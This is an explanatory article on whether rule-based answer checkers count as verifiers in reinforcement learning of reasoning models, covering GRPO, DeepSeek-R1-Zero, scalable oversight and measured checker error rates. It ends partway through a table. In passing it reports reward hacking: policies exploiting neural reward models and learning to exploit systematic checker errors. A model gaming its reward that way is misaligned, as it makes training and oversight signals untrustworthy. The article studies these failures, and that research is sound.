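# Are rule-based answer checkers verifiers? Learned and programmed checking in the dispute over oversight research

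## How a checker trains a reasoning model, and what oversight research was accused of

A verifier, in the broad sense, is anything that takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns a verdict on whether the solution is correct. Some are learned verifiers, which are trained models that read a solution and score it. Others are programmed checkers, which are ordinary programs that compare a final answer with a stored one or run submitted code against a set of tests. AI developers use both to train language models on mathematics and programming, because the verdict can serve as a reward, and a model rewarded for correct solutions tends to produce more of them.

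In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 and a related experimental model, R1-Zero, which had learned to work through hard mathematics problems using rewards computed entirely by programs. The result bears on a dispute within AI safety. Some researchers study how people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily judge, and critics have accused them of also making AI systems more capable by improving feedback and verification. R1-Zero seems to be evidence for or against that accusation depending on whether a short answer-matching program is a verifier, and people use that word in different ways.

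### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so it can give different responses to the same question. Reinforcement learning uses this variation to train the model without needing worked solutions. The model in training, called the policy, samples several responses to a question, and a scorer gives each one a number, called the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less so. The process repeats with the updated model.

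Raw rewards need a point of comparison, because a reward of 1 carries much more information on a question the model nearly always gets wrong than on one it always answers correctly. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, compares rewards with the predictions of a second network, the value function, which is trained alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, objected that this second network is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a similar amount of memory and computation, and that it is hard to train well when only the last token of a response receives a score. The paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function and compares each response's reward with the rewards for other responses to the same question.

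For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, GRPO gives response i an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

In words, this is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the question is how many positive divisors 36 has, and four sampled responses end in 9, 8, 10 and 6. A program compares each with the correct answer, 9, and returns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The first response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the first response more probable and the other three less probable.

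*OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of these algorithms, points out that the exact sizes depend on the convention for the standard deviation. The figures above divide the sum of squared deviations by four. Dividing by three, as statisticians do when estimating from a sample, would give +1.5 and −0.5, with the same signs and ranking.

When rewards are either 0 or 1, the advantages depend on p, the share of responses that the checker accepts. An accepted response gets √((1 − p)/p), and a rejected one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). An accepted response therefore has an advantage of about 7.9 if it is the only one accepted out of 64, but 1 if half the group is accepted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of the method's biases, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong.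 If every response gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So the method needs questions that the model already solves some of the time.

To turn advantages into changes of probability, the optimiser multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1, which reduces how far a single batch tends to move the policy. A further penalty discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model. In the basic form of GRPO, every token of a response receives the same advantage because the reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. A lucky answer at the end of bad reasoning therefore reinforces the bad reasoning too. A process reward instead scores the individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* also tried this, on the ground that an outcome reward might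 not be sufficient or efficient for complex mathematics.

This calculation uses only the checker's verdicts, so any mistakes in them affect training. If the program in the example also accepted the response ending in 8 (a false positive), the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training would strengthen the wrong response as much as the right one. If the program rejected the correct response (a false negative), say because the model had written "nine" and the program expected a numeral, all four rewards would be 0 and the group would have no effect on training.

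GRPO also works the same way whatever produces the scores. It was first used in the experiments of *DeepSeekMath*, where the scores came from a reward model, a network that DeepSeek had trained to output rewards. The training drew on a pool of about 144,000 questions, with 64 sampled responses per question. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek later replaced the reward model with programs.

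### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on examples of human reasoning. Only programs assigned the rewards: an answer matcher compared final answers with stored reference answers, a code executor ran submitted programs against tests, and a format checker examined the layout of the response. On a mathematics question, the correctness reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Subjects like mathematics and coding suit this method because, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* explains, their problems have verifiable answers, while judgements about which chatbot reply people would prefer are subjective.

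DeepSeek chose its training questions to fit the checkers. Its reasoning data consisted of 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug-fixing problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

DeepSeek measured the effect on AIME 2024, that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. In the revised version of DeepSeek's paper, R1-Zero's pass@1, the average share of sampled responses that are correct, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The first version, from January 2025, gave a lower final figure for the same model. Nature Asia's press release for the peer-reviewed 2025 paper also gives 77.9% for R1-Zero, and it gives 79.8% for R1, whose longer training included later stages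 with learned models as judges. On this test, training with programmed checkers alone brought R1-Zero within two points of R1.

The checker accounts for only part of the gain. DeepSeek ran a similar large-scale training on a smaller base model, Qwen-32B, for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on the same examination. A Qwen model of that size scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on responses that R1 had helped to produce. Rewards can only select among responses that the policy already produces, and a stronger base model produces better ones. The choice of GRPO seems to have mattered less. When DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using another of its own models, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting. After careful tuning it came close to GRPO, but it used more compute.

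DeepSeek used no neural reward model on the reasoning tasks, for either outcomes or steps, because it had found such models prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the policy finds responses that raise the measured score without being better solutions. It added that retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the whole pipeline. DeepSeek also objected to process reward models because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Annotation by models may be unsatisfactory, and annotation by people does not scale.

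These reasons are DeepSeek's account of what went wrong in its own runs, and it was careful not to overgeneralize from them. It listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, but said such failures do not show that the approach cannot produce good reasoning models. It also found process reward models good at reranking a set of finished responses and at guiding a search. It objected that these benefits were small compared with the extra computation the models required during large-scale training.

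### Oversight research and its side effects

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems reliably on tasks that people find hard to judge unaided. Its emphasis has changed over time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues meant supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. They also ran a small experiment in which people who answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. Other proposals have AI systems debate each other, or have several weaker systems supervise a stronger one. The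 supervision can take the form of labels, critiques or reward signals, according to *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks. LessWrong's *Scalable Oversight* includes among the field's aims a training signal that a model cannot easily hack. That aim brings the field close to ordinary reinforcement learning, where developers want the same thing for their own reasons. It is less clear whether they have taken it from oversight research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production, although laboratories do not publish everything they do.

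A capabilities externality is a gain in general AI capability that safety research causes as a side effect. The term comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which points out that a researcher may raise a model's score on a safety metric alone, or may raise it by making the model more capable overall, in which case the net effect on safety is uncertain. One example is training on human preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy them may simply make it smarter. Another example is truthfulness, which Hendrycks and Mazeika divide into accuracy, calibration and honesty. They advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty, because higher accuracy plainly advances general capabilities. Verification of answers falls under accuracy. They ask researchers to measure the effects on both capabilities and safety and to show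 that the balance has improved, but they do not hold that capability gains are bad in themselves.

Oversight research is accused of having a large externality. The post *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* says that scalable oversight looks "mostly like capabilities research". For verifiers, the accusation is that work on telling good AI outputs from bad ones helped developers build stronger models.

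R1-Zero's gain of 62 percentage points on a hard examination seems to refute or confirm the accusation depending on whether its answer matcher counts as a verifier. Some people say R1-Zero had "no verifier", which would mean the gain came without what oversight research is supposed to have contributed. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses "a verifier" for something that sets the reward by an equivalence test, and *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* describes training in the style of R1-Zero as limited to tasks that allow rule-based answer verification. In this usage, a verifier's verdicts drove the whole gain. The training run is the same on both readings. It remains open whether the checker was a verifier in the sense that the accusation needs, and whether DeepSeek owed any part of the checker to oversight research.

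## What counts as a verifier

Computer scientists used the term "verifier" long before anyone trained a language model with one. Machine learning researchers have since used it in several senses, which differ on whether a verifier has to be a trained model, and people often don't say which sense they mean. R1-Zero's answer matcher is a verifier in most of these senses. It is harder to say what the matcher can do with a problem that has no stored answer.

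### Four uses of the word

The most exact definition comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory that it takes to solve them. Take the question whether 8,051 is composite, meaning that it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. Finding such a divisor by hand takes a while. But if someone proposes 83, one division settles the matter, because 8,051 = 83 × 97. The proposed divisor is a certificate, and the procedure that carries out the division is a verifier. In general, a verifier for a family of yes-or-no questions is an algorithm V that takes a question x and a certificate c and satisfies

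$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes} \iff V(x, c) \text{ accepts for some short certificate } c$$

V must also run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. A certificate is "short" if its length is limited in the same way. The families of questions that have such a verifier make up the class NP.

The condition requires completeness, meaning that every question whose answer is yes has a certificate that V accepts, and soundness, meaning that no certificate leads V to accept a question whose answer is no. In interactive proofs, a related setting, the prover has unlimited computing power and may be dishonest, so soundness has to hold against deliberate attempts to fool the verifier. A reward program is in a somewhat similar position, although the policy need not intend any deception. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi,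 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that training amplifies whatever the program accepts, including wrong responses.

The complexity theorist's definition does not involve training, so an ordinary program can be a verifier in this sense. But V must work for every question in an infinite family, and it receives only the question and the certificate, with no stored answer. If the family were finite, a lookup table would satisfy the definition, which would then exclude nothing.

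In machine learning, OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) uses "verifier" more narrowly, to mean a trained model that scores solutions. Cobbe and colleagues trained a language model to read a problem and a candidate solution and output the probability that the solution was correct. For each test problem, a second model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked the one with the highest score. This improved results on school arithmetic by about as much as making the model 30 times larger. To prepare the verifier's training data, Cobbe and colleagues also compared the final answers of sampled solutions with the stored answers, but they called that step labelling. DeepSeek's answer matcher does essentially the same job, so someone who learned the word from this work could easily conclude that R1-Zero had no verifier.

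Three years later, *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, used the word for the program. It introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training in which a verification function replaces the reward model. The function takes a prompt and a response and returns a fixed positive reward if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The practice is older than the name, since *Tulu 3* presents the method as a simplified form of earlier ones, including reinforcement learning from the results of running code.

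In the *Tulu 3* data, every prompt comes with its own "binary verifier". Exactly half of the 29,946 prompts are mathematics problems, for which a program extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one. The other half are instructions with a constraint that a program can test, such as a minimum of 300 words. These have no stored answer to compare with, but *Tulu 3* describes the whole set as prompts "with ground truth labels".

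This broader use is now common in work on RLVR. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) defines the reward as the output of a "task-specific rule-based verifier" whose inputs are the model's answer and the correct answer. Gupta and Joshi count three kinds of verifier: answer checkers, execution of code or proofs, and models used as judges.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls its reward program a "rule-based reward model", although the program contains no trained network, so a reader cannot tell from the phrase "reward model" alone whether a trained network scored the responses. The paper's conclusion names "a reliable verifier" as one of the keys to drawing out a model's reasoning ability, along with hard questions and enough computing power. Only programs scored R1-Zero's responses, so DeepSeek evidently counts them as verifiers. The paper also uses the term "self-verification", but for R1-Zero's habit of rechecking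 its own work in the middle of a response. The policy does this rechecking, and DeepSeek's rewards did not score it directly.

The meaning of "reward model" varies just as much in other work. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, notes that a reward model may also be called a verifier or evaluator. The survey first defines reward models broadly enough to include hand-written rules, but afterwards uses the term for trained models by default, to match earlier literature.

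### What "learned or programmed" leaves out

To call a verifier learned or programmed is to describe where its verdicts come from. It is easy to read more into the label. One might suppose that a program needs stored answers, looks only at the final result and has no use after training, whereas a trained model can judge anything at any time. These are separate matters, and it helps to ask four questions about any checker:

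- Is the judge trained or written?
- Does it need an answer key at the moment of judging?
- Does it judge the result or the steps?
- Is it available when people use the model, or only during training?

The table applies them to six common checkers. Lean, in the third row, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a program can check. An outcome reward model is a trained model that scores a whole solution by how likely it is to be correct, and a process reward model scores each step.

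| Checker | Trained or written? | Needs an answer key to judge? | Result or steps? | Available in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Written | Yes | Result | Only where someone has stored the answer |
| Unit tests | Written | In part: usually expected outputs for chosen inputs | Result | Only where someone has supplied tests |
| Lean proof check | Written | No | Steps | Yes, given a formal statement and proof |
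| Outcome reward model | Trained | No | Result | Yes |
| Process reward model | Trained | No | Steps | Yes |
| Model that compares with a key | Trained | Yes | Result | Only where someone has stored the answer |

Exact match and a model that compares answers with a key differ only in the first column. A Lean proof check and a process reward model also differ there, and otherwise only in that the Lean check needs formal input. We can therefore infer little about the other three properties from knowing that a checker is a program. The table leaves out reliability, which differs a good deal within each pair. For example, a Lean check determines whether a proof establishes its formal statement, while a process reward model only estimates whether a step is sound.

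The column on answer keys shows only whether a checker needs a key when it judges, and a trained model may have needed one during training. The verifier built by Cobbe and colleagues, for example, ranked solutions to test problems without seeing the answers, but its training labels came from stored answers. Unit tests count as written rather than learned, even if a language model wrote them, because running the code produces the verdict.

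It can also be hard to tell whether a verifier judges results or steps. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues was trained to predict whether a finished solution reached the right answer, but by default it gave a score after every token. Those scores are better described as a running forecast of the result than as judgments of the steps. The choice between results and steps also affects what counts as a mistake. If the reward is supposed to reflect only the final answer, accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is no error, but Gupta and Joshi note that it is a false positive if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning.

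R1-Zero's correctness rewards belong in the first two rows. The proofs that DeepSeek left out might have belonged in the third.

### The argument that R1-Zero had no verifier

Spelled out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A verifier is a trained model that judges whether solutions are correct.
2. No trained model judged R1-Zero's responses during training.
3. Therefore R1-Zero learned without a verifier.
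4. R1-Zero nevertheless became much better at mathematics.
5. Therefore large gains in reasoning do not require verifiers.

The facts about R1-Zero are undisputed, but the definition of "verifier" in the first line is the weak point. Cobbe and colleagues' usage supports it, whereas complexity theory, *Tulu 3* and DeepSeek's own paper all use the word for programs.

If we adopt the narrow definition, it is true that R1-Zero learned without a verifier, in the sense that no trained model judged its responses, which nobody disputes. But most readers will take "verifiers" in the last line to mean checks on correctness in general, and DeepSeek ran such a check on R1-Zero's responses throughout training. The run therefore cannot show that checking is unnecessary. At most, it shows that developers can do without trained judges on problems for which they have stored answers or tests.

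"Verifier-free" also has technical uses, and R1-Zero does not fit them. Gupta and Joshi separate the usual RLVR rewards from newer ones that lack either a trusted reference or a checker. One of these takes the policy's own majority vote as the correct answer, another has a judging model score the response against a rubric, and a third rewards the policy according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer. They appear to use "verifier-free" for the third, which keeps the answer key but does not compare the policy's answer with it, whereas R1-Zero's reward did make that comparison.

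### Is comparison with a key just labelled data?

A better argument for "no verifier" does not depend on whether the judge is trained. It holds that an answer matcher contributes no judgement of its own. If k(x) is the stored answer to problem x and a(y) is the final answer in response y, the matcher computes

$$V(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(y) = k(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

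All the information about what is correct is in the answer key k, which covers only problems that somebody has already solved, so the matcher can't check answers to any others. Training an image classifier on labelled photographs also involves comparing outputs with stored labels, and people don't usually call that comparison a verifier. On this view, R1-Zero learned mathematics from labelled data, and calling its equality test a "verifier" overstates what the test does.

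This objection matters in practice because people most need help with checking when they do not know the answer, and an answer matcher cannot help them then. But the objection applies only to programs that use an answer key, and not all do. Three problems show where it applies and where it does not.

Suppose a café buys 14 crates of 18 oranges, squeezes three oranges into each glass of juice and charges $4 a glass. A model is asked how much the café takes if it sells every glass, and it answers $336. The problem is not in any training set, so an exact-match program has no stored answer and can give no verdict. Somebody could work the problem out and store 336, but then that person would have done the judging. The objection succeeds here because a trained verifier of the kind that Cobbe and colleagues built could return a probability that the answer is correct, though perhaps a badly wrong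 one, even if nobody had solved the problem yet.

**A satisfiability formula.** The task is to make a logical formula true by choosing a value, true or false, for each variable. Take

$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor z) \land (\lnot y \lor \lnot z)$$

which requires that x or y be true, that x be false or z true, and that y or z be false. Suppose a model proposes x = true, y = false, z = true. A short program puts the values in, finds that all three parts hold and accepts. It needs no training and no stored solution, and it would do the same for a formula that it had never processed before. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments, so trying them all is hopeless, but checking a proposed one still takes a single pass through the formula. This is a verifier in the complexity theorist's sense, and the labelled-data objection does not apply to it.

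A stored answer would make this checker worse. The assignment x = false, y = true, z = false also satisfies the formula, but an exact-match program that had stored only the other solution would reject it, producing a false negative. The key-free program accepts both solutions, but it can confirm only that a proposed assignment works. If a model's answer is that a formula has no solution, there are no values to put in, and no known type of certificate for such claims is always short.

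**A formal proof.** Suppose a model writes a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that every inference follows from the rules. It doesn't need an answer key either, and it would work the same way for a theorem no one had proved before. But Gupta and Joshi stress that the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to make sure that this statement matches what people meant. In the café problem, Lean could confirm that 14 × 18 ÷ 3 × 4 = 336, but not that this expression correctly represents the story about oranges.

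The objection therefore holds for exact match but not for programmed checkers in general. Whether a program can judge answers to a new problem depends largely on the problem. A satisfiability formula fully specifies what a solution must do, so a program can test a proposed solution directly. The word problem also determines its answer, but a program would first have to translate the English into arithmetic, which is most of the work of solving it.

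For R1-Zero, the objection therefore applies to the mathematics questions, which are also the closest to the exam DeepSeek used to measure the improvement. It applies less clearly to the programming questions because, although unit tests often contain expected outputs, which are a small answer key, they do not contain the program the model has to write.

Even for exact match, the term "labelled data" can mislead, because a label in ordinary supervised training is an output for the model to reproduce. R1-Zero's answer key contained only final answers, and the policy had to produce the reasoning itself. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 10,400 training steps, each using 16 responses to each of 32 questions. None of those roughly 5.3 million responses existed when DeepSeek assembled the key. With one stored answer, an answer matcher can judge any number of new responses to the same problem, however they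 reach the answer, but it can't judge responses to any other problem. Whether that is enough to make it a verifier is partly a matter of definition.

### Where Setlur and colleagues draw the line

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) divides methods for training reasoning models into verifier-free and verifier-based ones, depending on whether they reproduce outputs or score them. A verifier-free method fine-tunes a model to imitate solutions from an expert, which may be a person or another model, and uses no rewards. A verifier-based method has no access to an expert. It samples solutions from the model itself and gets reward labels for them from an annotator. The definition explicitly does not require a learned verifier. Setlur and colleagues name 0/1 outcome rewards and simple pattern matching as sufficient, and list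 R1 among the verifier-based methods.

They care about the line because they prove that it affects performance. Their reward is 0 for each token until a response reaches a correct solution and 1 for each token afterwards, so a response earns more by reaching one sooner. H is the number of tokens the model may use, and n is the number of training samples, which are expert solutions for imitation and scored attempts for the verifier-based method. The theorem covers base models whose solutions vary a lot in how quickly they succeed, and which have a fair chance of doing better than their own average. For such models, imitation can fall short of the best available expert by an amount that grows like H/√n, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most an amount that grows like H/n. If H and n both rise from 1,000 to 100,000, the shortfall from imitation becomes ten times larger,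 and the bound for the verifier-based method stays about the same.

The method in the proof uses a learned verifier. It scores a batch of sampled solutions, trains classifiers to predict the scores, and then trains the policy to do well even under the least favourable classifier that fits the data. Setlur and colleagues treat learning a verifier as one of two common routes. Developers can train a verifier on problems with known answers and hope it stays accurate on new problems, where it helps choose among solutions. Or they can train the policy directly on 0/1 rewards for a fixed set of problems, as DeepSeek did, and hope the policy generalises to new ones. In the second route the checker never has to check solutions to new problems, so an answer matcher could be enough for R1-Zero and still be no help to a user with an unsolved problem.

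Setlur and colleagues' classification gives a clear answer about R1, but the methods they call verifier-free can also depend on answer checking. They say that a common way to obtain expert solutions is to sample many from the base model and keep the correct ones, as they did in one of their own experiments. The same answer key can therefore serve a verifier-free method, if developers use it to select solutions for imitation, or a verifier-based one, if they use it to reward the policy's attempts. "Verifier-free" in their sense describes the fine-tuning step, and an answer matcher may well have filtered the data for that step.

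## Checkers that compare an answer with a key

An answer matcher makes a single comparison, but it first has to find the policy's final answer, which may follow thousands of words of reasoning. That answer can mean the same thing as the stored one and still look quite different. Most of the errors researchers have measured in these programs come from such differences in form.

### From response to reward

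Suppose the question is how likely two tosses of a fair coin are to come out the same, and the answer key contains 1/2. A typical checker goes through five steps:

1. It finds the final answer in the response. Developers make this easier by telling the model where to put it. DeepSeek, for example, required a specified format, such as a box around the answer.
2. It strips formatting that doesn't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces, a full stop at the end, or commands in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write mathematics.
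3. It parses what is left, turning a string of characters into a number or an algebraic expression.
4. It tests whether the result is equivalent to the key. It can compare the two as strings, or as numbers with a small tolerance for rounding. It can also have a computer algebra program subtract one expression from the other and simplify. If nothing remains, the two are equal, which is how a program can tell that x(x + 3) − 2 is the same as x² + 3x − 2.
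5. It returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three responses to the coin question end in 1/2, 0.5 and 50%, all of which are right. A strict checker that compares strings without parsing them gives the responses scores of 1, 0 and 0. A lenient checker that converts each answer to a number, reading the percent sign as division by 100, gives all three a 1.

Leniency also causes errors. If the task is to write 0.5 as a fraction, the key is again 1/2, but the lenient checker also accepts "0.5", which only repeats the question. The strict checker correctly rejects it. Neither program takes the question as input, so neither can accept a decimal where it is fine and reject it where it is wrong. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as a function that decides whether two answers are equivalent given the question, but notes that the question is an optional input.

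A checker can also be too lenient in the first step. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated responses to simple arithmetic problems to expose faulty checkers. One checker, which took the first number in the response as the answer, passed 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the rest. Since Ray designed the responses to cause errors, these figures don't measure how often a model would produce such responses by itself.

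Ray also tested Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker from the company Hugging Face, on a smaller set. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the task requires. A stricter checker rejected all 60, and neither program rejected any of the 40 correct responses. But the stricter one failed to parse 24% of the responses, against 10% for Math-Verify, and Ray warns that an overly strict checker can reject valid answers in other formats.

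It is unclear how lenient DeepSeek's matching was for R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek later selected some of R1-Zero's correct responses to train R1, and that it compared mathematical answers for this step using SymPy, an open-source computer algebra library. DeepSeek therefore at least had a lenient checker available.

### What one wrong rejection costs

Suppose the policy gives four responses to the coin question, ending in 1/2, 0.5, 1/4 and 1/3. The first two are right. A checker that accepts both gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

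The strict checker rejects 0.5, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 and the advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The second response now has the same negative advantage as the two wrong ones. GRPO applies the advantage to every token, so training makes the sound reasoning in that response less probable along with the final decimal. The response ending in 1/2 gets a larger advantage than it would with a perfect checker. The policy still learns something about probability from this group, but it also learns to write answers as fractions.

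This second lesson can matter more than it seems to here. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

### Error rates and the learning signal

Two rates describe how often a checker errs. The false-positive rate α is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and the false-negative rate β is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat a checker as a noisy channel with these two rates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) combines them into one number, which statisticians call Youden's index:

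$$J = 1 - \alpha - \beta$$

A perfect checker has J = 1. If a checker accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, J = 0.

To see what J does to training, assume that errors are random, in the sense that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. A correct response then gets an average reward of 1 − β and a wrong one gets α. The difference between them is J. If a share c of the responses is correct, the average reward over all of them is

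$$c(1-\beta) + (1-c)\alpha = \alpha + Jc$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward. In a large group, this leaves on average

$$\text{correct: } (1-\beta) - (\alpha + Jc) = J(1-c) \qquad \text{wrong: } \alpha - (\alpha + Jc) = -Jc$$

With a perfect checker these would be 1 − c and −c, so random errors multiply both by J. If J is positive, the policy still improves, but more slowly. If J is zero, it gets no guidance, and if J is negative, training favours wrong responses.

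In a made-up example, 40% of responses are correct, and the checker accepts 5% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones. Then J = 0.75 and the average reward is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.35. On average, correct responses score 0.45 above this and wrong ones 0.30 below it. With a perfect checker, these distances would be 0.60 and 0.40, so the checker's errors shrink both by a quarter.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which falls here from 0.490 to 0.477. The advantages are therefore 0.77 times as large as they would be with a perfect checker, rather than 0.75 times.

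On hard questions, the division of errors between rejecting correct responses and accepting wrong ones matters much more. Suppose only 1% of responses are correct. With a perfect checker, a correct response has an average advantage of about 9.95 in a large group. If the checker rejects 5% of correct responses but makes no other errors, this falls only to 9.70. If it instead accepts 5% of wrong responses, the advantage falls to 3.98, although J is 0.95 in both cases. Most of the accepted responses are then wrong, because wrong responses are so much more common. Developers training on hard questions therefore have good reason to prefer a checker that rejects too much over one that accepts too much.

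This analysis is weak where it assumes that errors are random. The strict checker in the coin example rejects 0.5 every time, so the policy can learn to avoid decimals. Gupta and Joshi call such errors systematic, because they depend on some property of the response other than its correctness. J measures how often a checker errs, but not whether the policy can learn to avoid or exploit the errors.

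Errors also tend to cluster on the same questions. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined 24,998 groups of responses from a small Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors in the same group (independent errors would give 0). Gupta and Joshi caution that some of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions. An unusual expression in the key could also cause correlated errors, because the checker may reject every correct response to that question. The group then has no effect on training.

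### How often answer checkers err

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common checkers on model outputs. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets used for reinforcement learning, had several models answer them, and asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each answer agreed with the key. Two people independently labelled 1,000 examples, and GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with theirs. The main results cover responses by a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

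Huang and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts (1 − β). On mathematics, precision was at least 0.99 for all three checkers, but recall was lower. The first column of figures in the table is an average over the four datasets. The second is for Skywork-OR1, the dataset with the lowest recall, and the third is for a separate set of questions from general science and related fields.

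| Checker | Main method | Recall, mathematics | Recall, Skywork-OR1 | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | String matching | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | Parses LaTeX | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | Parses LaTeX | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

On mathematics, these programs rejected between 7% and 14% of correct responses on average. One rejected response gave an angle as 45° where the key had π/4. Another wrote out the formula n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the key had the equivalent symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n. On the science questions, two of the three checkers rejected more than half of the correct responses.

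The checkers' recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to questions that only strong models can solve, whose answers tend to be more complicated and harder for rules to match. If they are right, a checker's false-negative rate can rise during training simply because the policy improves.

The high precision may not hold for a weaker model, because precision depends on the share of responses that are correct. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and a checker has a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.90. Its false-positive rate is then about 0.9%. If the same checker, with the same error rates, is applied to a policy that is right only 1% of the time, about half of the responses it accepts will be wrong. Huang and colleagues measured precision on a strong model's outputs, and a base model at the start of training may be much weaker.

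Xu and colleagues studied false negatives on a larger scale. They generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed a checker called Prime Verifier. Two language models then judged these responses again, and both considered about 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 of those by hand and disagreed with the models on only one.

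The paper's abstract reports this as over 38% of "model-generated responses", but it is the share of rejected responses that were correct. It is not a false-negative rate, which would be a share of all correct responses, including those that the checker accepted. Four responses to each of 250,000 problems make a million, so if Prime Verifier rightly accepted all the responses that it did not reject, the false-negative rate was about 10%. The rate would be higher if many of the responses that it did not reject were left out of the count because they had no boxed answer. This rough estimate fits well with the recall that Huang and colleagues found.

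A false-negative rate of around 10% can make many problems useless for training. When Xu and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on 5,000 hard problems, Prime Verifier found no correct response for 50% of the problems early in training. According to the language models that checked its verdicts, the true figure was 35%, so the policy had solved the other 15% of problems at least once but received no reward.

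Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided the need for labels altogether. Xin took 4,990 stored answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a space or reordering a set. If a checker rejects such a rewrite of its own key, it has made an error, and nobody has to judge the case. The audit covered four configurations of common checkers:

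| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Without synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| String, then number, then SymPy | 87.3% | 88.3% |
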